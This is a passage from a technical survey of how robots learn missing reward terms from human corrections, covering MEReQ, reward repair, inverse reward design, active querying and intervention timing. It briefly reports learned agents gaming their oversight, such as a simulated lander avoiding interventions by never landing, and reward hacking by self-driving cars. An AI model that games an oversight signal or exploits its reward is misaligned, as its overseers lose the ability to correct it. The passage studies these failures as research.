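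In simulated bottle pushing, the robot needed 1,707 steps of expert control to reach a 5% intervention rate with this extra evidence and 3,338 without it. In three other tasks, the extra evidence saved little expert control and mainly improved stability, because takeovers give an erratic gradient once they become rare.

### Driving, pushing and grasping

Chen and colleagues tested MEReQ on four simulated tasks. In each one, the expert's reward was the old reward plus a single term:

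- a car on a three-lane motorway should keep to the right-hand lane (a weight of +0.5)
- an arm pushing a wine bottle should push near its base (−0.8 on height above the table)
- an arm wiping a whiteboard should press harder (+2.0 on contact force)
- an arm picking up a pillow should grasp it in the middle.

The simulated expert was a policy trained on the complete reward, and it took over according to fixed rules. In the bottle task, for example, it took over when the tool had been too high for five steps in a row and the bottle was still far from its goal.

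People then supervised three of the tasks. They used a keyboard to drive the simulated car and a 3D joystick to correct a real Fanuc arm as it pushed a bottle or grasped a pillow. Each task had one operator and three trials per method.

The table gives the average number of time steps under expert control before the intervention rate fell to 5%. The alternatives were relearning the whole reward from the old policy and using one of two imitation methods, HG-DAgger or IWR, which copy the expert's actions. Both imitation methods started from a clone of the old policy.

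| Task and expert | MEReQ | Whole reward | HG-DAgger | IWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, simulated expert | 1,819 | 4,330 | 1,871 | 2,284 |
| Bottle, simulated expert | 1,707 | 2,976 | 2,519 | 3,554 |
| Whiteboard, simulated expert | 925 | 1,899 | 1,268 | 4,236 |
| Pillow, simulated expert | 2,848 | 3,188 | 7,699 | 9,645 |
| Motorway, person | 654 | 1,270 | 864 | 927 |
| Bottle on real arm, person | 423 | 564 | 450 | 524 |
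| Pillow on real arm, person | 149 | 234 | 456 | 497 |

MEReQ has the lowest average in every row, and its advantage over relearning the whole reward supports learning only the difference. Its advantage over copying actions is less certain. On the real bottle task, MEReQ needed 27 fewer steps than HG-DAgger, but the 95% confidence interval on each figure extends more than 100 steps either way. In simulation, at a threshold of 15%, IWR needed 1,290 steps on the bottle task and MEReQ needed 1,604, although Chen and colleagues write that MEReQ's advantage holds at every threshold.

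These tasks suited the method because the old policy was good at everything except one thing, and the robot already measured the feature it needed. The operator of the simulated car also had instructions to keep right and a display showing the old and residual rewards for the current state, which an ordinary passenger would not have. Most of the corrections were about preferences for how to do the job. The bottle task comes closest to involving a hazard, because the real robot sometimes knocked the bottle over by pushing too high. After a few rounds, it rarely needed help.

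### When the intervention rate is low enough

A low intervention rate is an attractive stopping rule because researchers can't observe a person's reward directly but can time how long the person holds the joystick. In the simulated bottle task, Chen and colleagues could compare the intervention rate with the true reward. They took policies from each method after the intervention rate had fallen to 10% or less. The expert's average reward was −115.9, compared with −140.5 for MEReQ, −157.5 for HG-DAgger and −228.1 for IWR. Although all three learned policies met the stopping rule, the gap between IWR and the expert was more than four times the gap between MEReQ and the expert.

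The rule has a more serious weakness for hazards because it measures time spent intervening rather than harm. If every run lasts 100 steps and the person spends four of them steering away from a stove, the intervention rate is 4%. A robot with a 5% threshold would stop learning even though it needed rescuing in every run. Counting the runs that contain a takeover would detect this problem but not a rare hazard. In the motorway trial, a round had 50 runs of 40 steps. If a new danger appeared in two runs and the person drove throughout both, either measure would give 4%, which is still below the threshold.

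The robot would not learn from those two runs, because MEReQ checks the rate before it updates the weights. Updating once more before stopping would be an easy improvement. The loop should arguably continue after any takeover to prevent serious harm, whatever the rate.

A low intervention rate can also mean that the robot has stopped doing its job. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a simulated lander that avoids interventions for descending too fast by never coming near the ground. MEReQ partly guards against this by keeping the old policy's aims, and the lander did land when Pronovost and colleagues used residual Q-learning to combine its old policy with a penalty for interventions.

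### A weak policy to start from

Residual Q-learning relies on the old policy for everything the residual leaves out. Li and colleagues measured the effect of a poor old policy using a simulated car that had to park without touching the edges of the parking space. They compared starting from a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the true parking reward with starting from a less successful imitation of that policy.

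| Starting policy | Parked successfully, before | After | Stayed clear of the edges, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 99% | 58% | 96% |
| Imitation | 71% | 84% | 11% | 66% |

Adding a penalty for touching the edges helped both cars. It even improved the imitator's parking, probably because staying inside the lines guided it into the space, but the imitator still touched an edge in a third of its runs. The old policy has to give good guidance wherever the new policy takes the robot, which may be somewhere the old policy was not trained, for example on a detour around a hazard. Li and colleagues suggest including obvious aims, such as avoiding collisions, in the added reward so that the robot does not depend on the old policy for them.

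MEReQ also has a problem when the starting policy is weak. If an operator takes over because the arm is clumsy, the method will treat the takeover as evidence of a preference and may change a residual weight that was already right. The experiments avoided this by starting from policies trained on exactly the old reward.

### A hazard missing from the features or the simulator

The designer chooses MEReQ's residual features before learning starts. If they include only lane position and speed, takeovers cannot teach a car to avoid a patch of ice. MEReQ has no equivalent of the low β that indicates when a robot's features cannot explain a push. A gradient close to zero while the person keeps taking over might serve as a warning, since changing the weights on the listed features would then do little to improve the fit.

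Even with the right feature, the robot needs a simulator that includes the hazard. Suppose the coffee robot has a feature that is 1 whenever the cup is over the laptop, and someone takes over just as the cup gets there. The person takes four steps to move the cup clear and keeps control for another 16, so the person's count for the feature is 4. If the simulator was built before the laptop arrived, the simulated robot never carries the cup over a laptop, and the expected count is 0. The gradient is 4 − 0 = +4, so the robot learns that having the cup over the laptop is good.

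Adding the laptop to the simulator may not be enough, because MEReQ averages over whole runs. If the robot spends 10 steps of each 100-step run over the laptop, the expected count for a 20-step takeover is 2, and the gradient is 4 − 2 = +2, which still has the wrong sign. This happens because takeovers begin where the danger is, while the average includes time the robot spent elsewhere. Starting the simulation from the moment of the takeover would correct this. If the robot would have stayed over the laptop for nine more steps, the gradient becomes 4 − 9 = −5.

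The uncorrected stretches can also help. If the robot spent 60 acceptable steps away from the laptop before the takeover, the total is 4 in 80 steps against an expected 8, so the gradient is −4. The published tasks would hardly reveal this problem, because lane position and pushing height matter throughout a run, whereas many hazards are confined to one small area.

An old simulator can support the update when the person objects to something it already models, such as the height of a tool. Someone has to add a new object to the simulator in the right position. A laptop is easy to add, but for ice or a wet floor the simulator also needs to reproduce how the robot slides. Otherwise, the new policy may learn a swerve that fails on the real surface.

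Planning while the robot acts could reduce the need for a simulator. *Residual-MPPI* (2024) describes a method that plans this way to combine an old policy with an added reward, without further policy training. It predicts the results of actions with a model learned from 2,000 steps of data. On three simulated walking and running robots, it earned about as much reward as a version of residual Q-learning trained for 4 million steps. A robot could collect the 2,000 steps of data after the hazard appears, though some would have to come from contact with the hazard or something like it. The method also needs a designer to supply the added reward, so it could replace MEReQ's policy update but not its reward learning.

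### Repairing a hand-written reward

MEReQ starts with a policy whose reward is unknown and a short list of features that might be missing. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) instead starts with a hand-written reward and no list of what it lacks. In one of the paper's examples, a reward for high average speed on a motorway leads self-driving cars to block the slip road, so that nobody can join and slow the traffic down.

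Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a correction to each transition from a state s to a next state s′:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

A neural network computes the correction g from the state, the action and the next state, so the designer does not choose features. The state must still include information about the hazard. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, then collects runs from that policy and from a reference policy, such as an older controller. A person picks the better run in each pair, and the method updates the network to match those choices.

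If the written reward gives run A a score of 10 and run B a score of 6, but the person prefers B, the network could either raise B or lower A. The method favours lowering A. It adds two penalties to the usual loss for disagreeing with the person's choices, L_pref:

$$L(g) = L_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\xi_1)^2 + g(\xi_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\xi_{\text{better}})^2$$

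D⁺ contains the pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly, and the first penalty discourages changes to their rewards. D⁻ contains the pairs it ranks incorrectly, and the second penalty discourages changes to the reward of the run the person preferred. Both penalties weaken as evidence accumulates, so the method can eventually raise a reward that is too low. Favouring reductions suits new hazards, because a reward that doesn't penalise a danger scores the dangerous path too highly.

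A single comparison can sometimes be enough for the robot to find the best route. Suppose routes A, B, C and D have written scores of 10, 8, 5 and 3 but true values of 0, 9, 4 and 2, and the reference policy takes C. The robot first takes A, the person prefers C, and the correction lowers A's score below 5. The robot then takes B, which is the best route. But if D's true value were 12, the robot would still never take it. The person would keep preferring B to C, which agrees with the written reward, so the reward would not change. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe both kinds of case.

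### What the regret bound covers

A fuller version of the method explores more widely when the usual pair of policies would teach it too little. For this version, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a bound on the total regret. If J* is the best policy's expected reward and the method runs policies π¹ and π² in round t, then, apart from logarithmic factors,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(J^* - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(\pi_t^1) + J(\pi_t^2)\big]\Big) \le C\sqrt{T}$$

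The total loss can keep growing, but the bound on the average loss per round halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples. This bound matches that of an earlier method for learning rewards from comparisons, up to constant factors. The proof assumes that a run's true reward is a weighted sum of known features with bounded weights, and that people compare runs according to the noisily rational model.

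The experiments left out the extra exploration because it is impractical with neural networks, so the bound does not cover the tested version. That version runs the reference policy in every round. If the reference policy is worse than the best policy by a fixed amount, the total loss grows in proportion to T, not √T. Under a separate theorem, this version ends up at least as good as the reference policy, given unlimited data and error-free preferences. This guarantee helps little if the reference policy also ignores the hazard. Neither result limits the number of dangerous runs during training, so a robot would need to make its early attempts in simulation.

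### Results of the repairs

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the repairs in four simulations: choosing pandemic restrictions, giving insulin, merging traffic, and watering tomatoes in a small grid. A program generated the preferences from a ground-truth reward, and each result is an average of three runs. After two updates, the method beat every alternative in three simulations and tied with the best one in traffic. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four. It performed about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy, which is convenient in simulation but would be dangerous on a real robot arm carrying coffee.

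The method also worked when the written reward was too harsh rather than too generous. When the researchers changed the tomato reward so that it wrongly penalised some of the plants, the repair still succeeded but needed more comparisons. In the insulin task, training a policy on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair eventually made the policy worse, so a repaired reward may still contain errors that a policy can learn to exploit with further training.

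The method needed fewer comparisons than competing methods but still far more than a person correcting a robot could give. Each round used 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. At ten seconds each, 361 comparisons take about an hour and 6,241 more than 17 hours. The 361 comparisons pair each of 19 runs with each of 19 others, so ranking the 38 runs instead could save much of this effort.

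*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a closely related method that has worked on robot manipulation tasks. It also adds a learned correction to an existing reward, but it gives the network the old reward's value as an extra input and isn't biased towards lowering scores. The method did poorly on the tomato task. The written reward sent the agent to a sprinkler that made the tomatoes look watered, and all the comparisons the method learned from involved runs near the sprinkler, so it never learned about the tomatoes elsewhere. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that it did better on robots because the robots' original rewards already led them towards the goal. This is probably also true of a delivery robot that has met one new hazard, because its old reward is still right about most of the route.

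## A robot that suspects its reward is incomplete

The methods described so far start only when a person corrects the robot. Even a robot that estimates β to detect a missing feature has no data for that estimate until someone pushes it. That may be too late if the hazard wrecks the robot or injures someone on first contact. Before any correction, a robot can avoid whatever its training did not cover, or ask about it.

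### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target over dirt and grass. She gives grass a small penalty and does not think of lava. If the robot takes her reward literally, it will drive into any lava on its shortest path. A learned reward can fail less predictably. According to *GIFT* (2026), a reward learned from demonstrations with a paintbrush may give arbitrary values to scenes that contain modelling clay.

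Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants only in the environment she had in mind. Her reward made the robot behave well on dirt and grass. A reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot should consider it just as likely to reflect what she wants.

To calculate this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the noisily rational model to the writing of rewards. Alice is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it causes in the training environment scores well under her true weights θ. Turning this round gives the robot's belief about θ after it sees the reward she wrote, $\tilde\theta$:

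$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\tilde\theta)\big)}{Z(\theta)}\,P(\theta), \qquad Z(\theta) = \int \exp\big(\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\theta')\big)\,d\theta'$$

Φ(θ̃) gives the average feature counts of a robot that maximises Alice's reward in the training environment, and Φ(θ′) gives the same counts for any other reward she could have written. P(θ) is the robot's prior belief in θ, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. The robot's belief in θ therefore rises if Alice's reward leads to behaviour that scores highly under θ compared with the behaviour that the other rewards would have produced.

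The training environment has no lava, just as the coffee robot's demonstrations had no laptop, so training doesn't change the robot's belief about the lava weight. The robot keeps a range of possible weights, whereas ordinary training would give the planner a single number.

Z takes a lot of computation because the robot must solve a planning problem for each θ′. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced the integral with a sample of rewards, or with a sum over paths like the one in maximum-entropy learning. The second approximation treats Alice as if she had given β demonstrations with the counts Φ(θ̃).

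### Planning for the worst case

Keeping a range of weights makes no difference if the robot then plans with their average. Suppose the direct path to the target takes four steps, two of them over unfamiliar terrain, and a detour over familiar ground takes eight. Each step reduces the reward by 1, and the robot assigns equal probability to weights of −5, 0 and +5 for the unfamiliar terrain.

| Weight of unfamiliar terrain | Direct path scores | Detour scores |
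|---|---|---|
| −5 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +5 | +6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average goes straight across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a risk-averse planner, which draws a sample of weights from the robot's belief and picks the path with the best worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{\theta \in \text{sample}} \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

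This robot takes the detour. A stricter version uses the worst sampled weights for each step separately. If one sampled reward says that lava is bad and ice is good, and another says the reverse, a path over both may look harmless as a whole, but the stricter planner counts both as bad. It was also more robust in their tests, because each terrain only has to be bad under some sampled reward, not all of them under the same one.

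The robot's caution depends on the range of weights the designer allows. If the weights ran from −1 to +1, the worst case for the direct path would be −6 and the robot would cross. If the lowest weight were −20, it would accept a detour of 43 steps. Ellis and colleagues' robot avoided mud partly because of the same kind of design choice.

The planner also needs a reference point for measuring rewards. Subtracting the same amounts from the features of two actions doesn't change which one is better under any given reward. But if the designer happens to subtract amounts that make the second action's features zero, its reward is certain to be zero, and the cautious robot will choose it unless the first action is better under every sampled reward. Of the three reference points Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average feature counts from training worked best, probably because their test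 maps resembled the training map. Measuring rewards against the starting state makes a very uncertain robot stay where it is.

### Lavaland and the pot of gold

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid with dirt, grass, lava and a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. In the test maps, 5% of the cells were lava, and they measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

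In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava. With inverse reward design, it avoided lava reliably and did much better than a robot that took the written reward literally. The results appear as bar charts without exact figures. The literal robot was a weak baseline because it used a randomly drawn reward, which could have given lava a positive weight.

In a second version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. The literal robot could mistake lava for its goal. The cautious robot could not tell which sensor Alice's reward depended on, so it went to the target that both sensors detected.

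The hardest version of the experiment had no lava feature at all. Each cell produced 50 raw sensor readings, and the researchers fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. Many sets of 50 weights fit those terrains about equally well but assign different rewards to lava, so the worst-case planner still avoided it. This goes further than FERL, which needs a person to teach the missing feature. The planner did much less well when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. If the classifier mistook lava for the target, the reward function received no sign that the cell was unfamiliar, as when the coffee robot's camera misses the laptop.

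The main objection, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise themselves, is that the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. In the table above, it takes the detour even if the unfamiliar terrain is a pot of gold. Most new things in a home are harmless, such as a rug or a visitor's bag. A robot that avoided all of them would take longer and longer routes and might eventually find no acceptable one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would solve this.

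### Asking the designer

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) added questions that ask the designer to choose between rewards. In its example, Alice is designing a program that buys flights. She adjusts its reward until it picks a nonstop flight for $7, but she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and no test has exposed the mistake. The program can infer from her reward which flight she thinks is best, but not how she ranks the others. It therefore offers her two rewards that ignore stopovers. One would pick an $8 daytime flight, and the other a $6 overnight flight. She chooses the first, which shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

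The program chooses the question expected to reduce its uncertainty most. In simulations with noisily rational answers, even randomly chosen small sets of rewards outperformed plain inverse reward design after as few as five questions. With well-chosen questions, the program often recovered the true reward completely.

However, all the questions concern one training environment, so if it contains no lava, the robot cannot learn about lava from Alice's answers. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) therefore has the robot collect environments it meets in use, ask about them in batches and plan cautiously in the meantime. In a simulated grid, new features appeared with each of six batches, and the robot performed optimally after about 40 updates of its belief. Each batch took ten updates, so this happened before the last features had appeared. The robot was choosing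 from a fixed set of candidate rewards, so it may have inferred the later features' weights from the earlier ones, which it could not do for a real new hazard.

Liampas also found that, while the robot was unsure of the reward, its cautious paths earned much less than those of a planner that maximised the average of the possible rewards. In some maps the robot stayed close to its starting point. Liampas calls this "blindness to success". The best of the planners tested subtracts the variance of a cell's possible rewards from their average, which can make it choose a worse cell. A cell worth −5, 0 or +5 has an average of 0 and a variance of 16.7, so it scores −16.7. The planner therefore prefers a cell known to be worth −10, which scores −10, even though the uncertain cell cannot be worse than −5.

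### Choosing where and how to ask

In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) have the robot ask about single actions, which anyone can judge, whereas comparing reward functions takes an engineer. Their robot can do its task but has no information about which side effects people mind, such as breaking a vase on the way. It initially treats every action as harmless, then learns to predict whether an action causes no harm, mild harm or severe harm. The journal version, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), revises the calculations and adds studies with people.

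The robot first groups states with similar features. A delivery robot might have one group for concrete, one for grass and one for grass with puddles.

It then decides how many states to ask about from each group, favouring groups where earlier answers surprised it. In the journal version, the surprise in state s is

$$D(s) = \sum_{l} p(l \mid s)\,\log\frac{p(l \mid s)}{q(l \mid s)}$$

where l runs over the three levels of harm, q is the share of actions the robot expected to have that level, and p is the share according to the answers. If the robot expected one of four actions to be severely harmful and the answers say two, D is 0.14. With ten questions and group weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the groups get six, three and one. Every group gets at least one question, so the robot never stops checking a group that has seemed safe.

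The formula has two weaknesses. A robot facing a new hazard usually expects no harm, which makes q zero and D infinite unless the software replaces the zeros with small numbers. The shares also do not record which action is harmful. If the robot expects harm from turning left and the person reports harm from turning right, p and q are identical and D is zero.

The third step is to choose the form of the question. The robot can ask for approval of an action, a correction, a choice between two actions or a demonstration, and in some forms the person also says how severe the harm is. The 2024 version picks the form f with the highest value of

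$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\,C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}}$$

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer, C(f) is the effort of answering, t is the round number, n_f is how many times the robot has received answers in that form, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Anand and Saisubramanian call V_f the information gain, but it measures how far the robot's predictions still differ from the answers after training, so a low value favours the form.

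Suppose that in round 10 a person would approve or reject an action with probability 0.9 at an effort of 1, and would give a correction with probability 0.6 at an effort of 3. If V is 0.4 for approval and 0.1 for corrections, the first terms are 2.25 and 2.0. The robot has received six approvals and two corrections, so the second terms are 0.62 and 1.07. The totals are 2.87 for approval and 3.07 for corrections, so the robot asks for a correction, mainly because it has received few of them.

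Finally, the robot adds the answers to its data, retrains a classifier that predicts the harm of every action, and subtracts the effort from its budget. It repeats the round until the budget runs out. In the journal version, the robot can also stop once its predictions are close enough to the answers, but a robot that has confused left with right could pass that test.

### Turning answers into penalties

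The classifier's predictions become a penalty c of 0, 5 or 10 for no harm, mild harm or severe harm, which the robot subtracts from its task reward:

$$R(s,a) = R_{\text{task}}(s,a) - c(s,a)$$

Like a residual reward, the penalty leaves the original reward unchanged. Each move in the navigation task subtracts 1 from the robot's total reward, so the robot will go up to ten steps out of its way to avoid one severely harmful cell. The designer sets this limit, although the person decides which harms count as severe. Ten steps may be reasonable for avoiding damaged grass and far too few for avoiding a buried explosive.

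Some types of question produce wrong labels even when people answer correctly. If a person demonstrates one safe action and the robot had planned a different safe action, the robot labels its own plan as severely harmful, which only makes it overcautious. If a person has to choose between two dangerous actions, the robot labels the chosen one as harmless, which is a more serious mistake. When the robot uses several types of question, later answers can correct these labels.

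### Four simulations and a robot arm

Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method on four simulated tasks: crossing a city with grass and puddles, getting past vases, pushing a box through hazard zones, and playing the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. They compared it with a robot that ignored side effects, one that knew all the true penalties, and an earlier method that chooses the form of question by estimating how reliably people answer. They also tested versions that always used the lowest-cost form of question, always used the form people were most likely to answer, or asked about random states. Adaptive querying caused about as much harm as the best of the other learning methods, or less. The table shows the average cost of completing each task, where lower is better.

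| Task | Ignores side effects | Earlier method | Adaptive querying | Knows true penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 36.1 | 40.1 | 49.2 | 51.4 |
| Vases | 36.0 | 37.4 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| Box | 39.8 | 42.2 | 46.2 | 44.6 |
| Freeway | 61,661 | 71,717 | 1,727 | 3,760 |

In Freeway, being hit sends the chicken back, so avoiding harm also gets the task done sooner. In the other tasks, avoiding harm takes longer. The adaptive robot took 36% longer than the careless one in the city and 75% longer among the vases, which is hard to reconcile with Anand and Saisubramanian's statement that task performance does not suffer substantially. Some of that extra time is needed to avoid breaking things. But among the vases the robot also took 16% longer than one that knew the true penalties, which suggests that it was avoiding some harmless actions.

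The journal version includes a study in which 30 people taught a Kinova arm to deliver a soft toy and a rigid box without hitting obstacles, some of them fragile. Each person taught the robot under four conditions, and the average penalty was 3.83 with adaptive querying, 5.00 with the earlier method, 10.50 when the robot asked only for demonstrations and 11.55 when it asked about random states.

The last two figures are good evidence that the form of a question and where it is asked both matter. The advantage over the earlier method is much less certain, since the difference of 1.17 is smaller than the standard error of 1.21. With the earlier method, every participant's robot ended with the same penalty, equal to one mild side effect. Penalties under adaptive querying varied so much that at least one participant's robot must have ended with a penalty of about 15. Where safety is the aim,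 a method that is slightly worse on average but never incurs such a large penalty could be the better choice.

Participants rated the robot's choice of states 3.14 out of 7 and its choice of question forms 3.79, both below the midpoint. The journal version nevertheless presents these ratings as a sign that people found the questions relevant. Perceived workload was slightly lower than with the earlier method, but the difference was not significant.

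### When a question is worth asking

In the unfamiliar terrain example, the cautious robot always scores −8. If it could ask first, it would take the detour when the weight was −5 and go straight otherwise, for an average of −2. The answer is worth 6 steps, and more if the robot makes the trip every day. If the terrain were either harmful or merely harmless, and the detour were only one step longer than the direct path, the answer would be worth half a step, and the robot should take the detour without asking.

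This calculation assumes that the robot knows what to ask about. In adaptive querying, the robot chooses from a list of states described by given features, so it can ask about a vase only if "vase" is one of those features. In the hardest version of Lavaland, caution worked even though the robot had no feature for lava.

A robot can also ask about the wrong gap in its reward. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have a robot ask people to choose between two paths, using questions that target features earlier demonstrations taught badly. The robot discards what it had inferred about those features, keeps what it learned about the well-taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. In simulation, this improved the learned reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case.

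As in Merker and colleagues' earlier work, the diagnosis depends on how much each feature varies between demonstrations. A feature that counts contact with a hazard never varies if the hazard is absent from the demonstrations, so the robot could treat the feature as well taught and never ask about it. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the diagnosis affect the robot's questions. In their study with 12 people, they gave the robot the correct diagnosis.

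That study also found that naming the uncertain feature made the questions easier and the answers more useful. In the earlier experiment with a real robot arm, Merker and colleagues found that people who only watched the robot's planned path often misjudged which feature it needed help with. But in simulations with a single badly taught feature, focusing on that feature improved the reward at first and then made it worse, because the answers did not show how to balance it against the others.

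A simpler rule is to ask for help whenever the situation is unfamiliar. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) begins with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to permanent high reward and the other to permanent low reward. Without help, no learner can be sure of choosing correctly, and it can't try both because a wrong first choice can't be undone. Their learner can ask a mentor, who shows it the right action before it acts, and it applies what it has learned to similar states. Plaut and colleagues prove that the learner's average loss compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both tend to zero.

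The guarantee weakens quickly as more numbers are needed to describe a state. With n numbers, the bound on total loss after T steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For the seven joint angles of a typical arm, halving the bound on average loss takes 65,536 times as many steps. The proof also requires a sensible measure of similarity, since a robot that rates lava as similar to wet soil will not ask the mentor about it. The mentor also has to answer before the robot acts, which is possible for an arm holding a cup of coffee but not for a car that has just reached a patch of ice.

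## What the moment of intervention reveals

A driver who sees ice ahead may grab the wheel before the car requests input. The timing of an intervention is evidence about the reward, separate from the correction that follows. In 2020 Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues based a learning method on the observation that supervisors judge a robot's behavior both by intervening and by not intervening. Most of the methods described so far learn only from the correction. MEReQ is a partial exception because it treats the robot's behavior early in each uninterrupted stretch as good enough.

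### A model of when people step in

What a robot can conclude from a person's inaction depends on why people intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. The person is more likely to take over if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. In their model, people compare the action they would take themselves with what they expect the robot to do, and intervene if the gain is worth the effort:

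$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s, a) = F\Big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}\big[Q(s,a')\big] - c\Big)$$

Here, a is the person's own preferred action, Q is an action's long-term value, $\hat\pi$ is the person's idea of how the robot behaves, and c is the effort of taking over. F is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at 0, 84% at 1 and 16% at −1.

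Suppose taking over would gain 2 if the jar is glass and 0.5 if it is plastic, and c is 1. The person then intervenes 84% of the time for glass and 31% for plastic. A robot that starts with a 50% probability of glass and sees the person do nothing lowers it to 19%. If c is 3, because the person is across the room, the probability falls only to 46%. A robot that underestimates the effort of intervening will therefore mistake inaction for approval.

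MILE trains one network for the policy the person wants and another for $\hat\pi$, so that together they predict when and how people intervened. On a real arm fitting an octagonal block through a hole, it reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each. In a study with ten people, it predicted interventions better than a network trained only to classify them. The model uses only the current state, so it cannot represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover.

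### Preferences from before and after a correction

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) use all of the robot's movement leading up to a correction. Their data come from 120 people who supervised a Kinova arm as it put blocks into matching holes on a board. The robot sometimes aimed slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour, and people could grab the arm at any time. Wang and Fitzgerald analysed 876 corrections that began in the first 90% of the planned movement.

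They turn each correction into pairs of states or paths, one of which the person presumably valued more than the other. They tried three kinds of pair:

- **Corrected over planned.** The person values the corrected path above the rest of the path the robot had planned. The robot can compare the average values of the two paths, or resample each path to 30 points and compare them point by point.
- **Steady decline.** The person values each state before the intervention above the one that follows, because the robot's behaviour is getting worse.
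- **Rise and fall.** The value rises to a peak while the robot seems to be doing well, then falls until the person steps in. Nobody observes the peak, so the method alternates between estimating where it was and learning the values.

A neural network V assigns the values. If the person preferred a to b, the probability of that preference under the network is

$$P(a \succ b) = F\left(\frac{V(a) - V(b)}{\sigma}\right)$$

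with σ, the assumed noise, set to 0.1. Suppose the arm passes through four states before a person grabs it, and that their values are 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.20 if the person wants the block in the blue hole. The drops of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.25 have probabilities of 84%, 69% and 99% under the steady-decline assumption. If the person wants the red hole, the arm is getting closer to the goal and the values might run the other way, from 0.20 up to 0.60. The same three pairs then have probabilities of 0.6%, 31% and 16%.

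To infer the goal, the method averages the logarithms of these probabilities for each candidate and applies the noisily rational formula to the averages. This gives the blue hole a probability of 93%. Adding the logarithms instead would give it more than 99.9%. Averaging is the more cautious choice, since neighbouring states in one movement are hardly independent evidence.

### What the timing predicted

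Nobody can observe a person's true values, so Wang and Fitzgerald tested the networks on two tasks: inferring the person's goal and predicting how many seconds remained before the person stepped in. The table gives results from model selection. Goal error measures how far the inferred probabilities are from a narrow peak around the true goal, and 0 is perfect.

| Preference pairs | Goal error | Forecast error in seconds |
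|---|---|---|
| Corrected over planned, whole path | 0.703 | 1.119 |
| Corrected over planned, point by point | 0.073 | 1.182 |
| Steady decline | 0.159 | 0.938 |
| Rise and fall | 0.239 | 1.109 |

The correction itself was the best evidence of the goal, but forecasts worked best when based on the decline before it. A weighted sum of features did much worse than a neural network, with goal errors between 1.57 and 2.88. Comparing every earlier state with every later one usually did worse than comparing neighbouring states, so the timing of a correction seems to be better evidence of local deterioration than of a complete ranking of states.

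The researchers then combined the point-by-point and steady-decline networks. The combined model did not significantly outperform the better of the two networks on either task, but it performed well on both. It also significantly outperformed a baseline adapted from MILE on both tasks (p < 0.001). The adaptation replaced MILE's two policies with two value functions, so the result does not show how the combined model would compare with MILE itself.

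When tested on people whose corrections were not in the training data, the combined model did about as well as before, while the baseline became significantly worse at inferring goals. Shuffling the order of the values made forecasts worse for five of the six models, which is good evidence that the forecasts depended on how the values changed over time.

These results are of limited use for new hazards. Training used the true goal of every movement, which a robot in use would not know. The forecasts covered only movements that someone corrected, so they do not show whether the model can predict if a correction will occur. The features describe how smoothly and directly the arm moves towards a goal, and none describes an object to avoid. Wang and Fitzgerald also did not use the learned values to change the robot's behaviour.

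An earlier analysis of the same data, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested which aspects of the motion predict when people correct the robot. A model with seven features predicted the timing better than one that used only path efficiency, as the usual noisily rational assumption does. Removing the distance to the goal improved the predictions. People seem to have paid more attention to whether the arm was moving as they expected than to its distance from the goal.

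That study also combined timing with where the person grasped the arm and the direction of the first movement. For corrections in the first 90% of the movement, the combination identified the goal better than either kind of evidence alone. Once the study included corrections from the last 10%, adding timing made the estimate worse. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very close to the goal.

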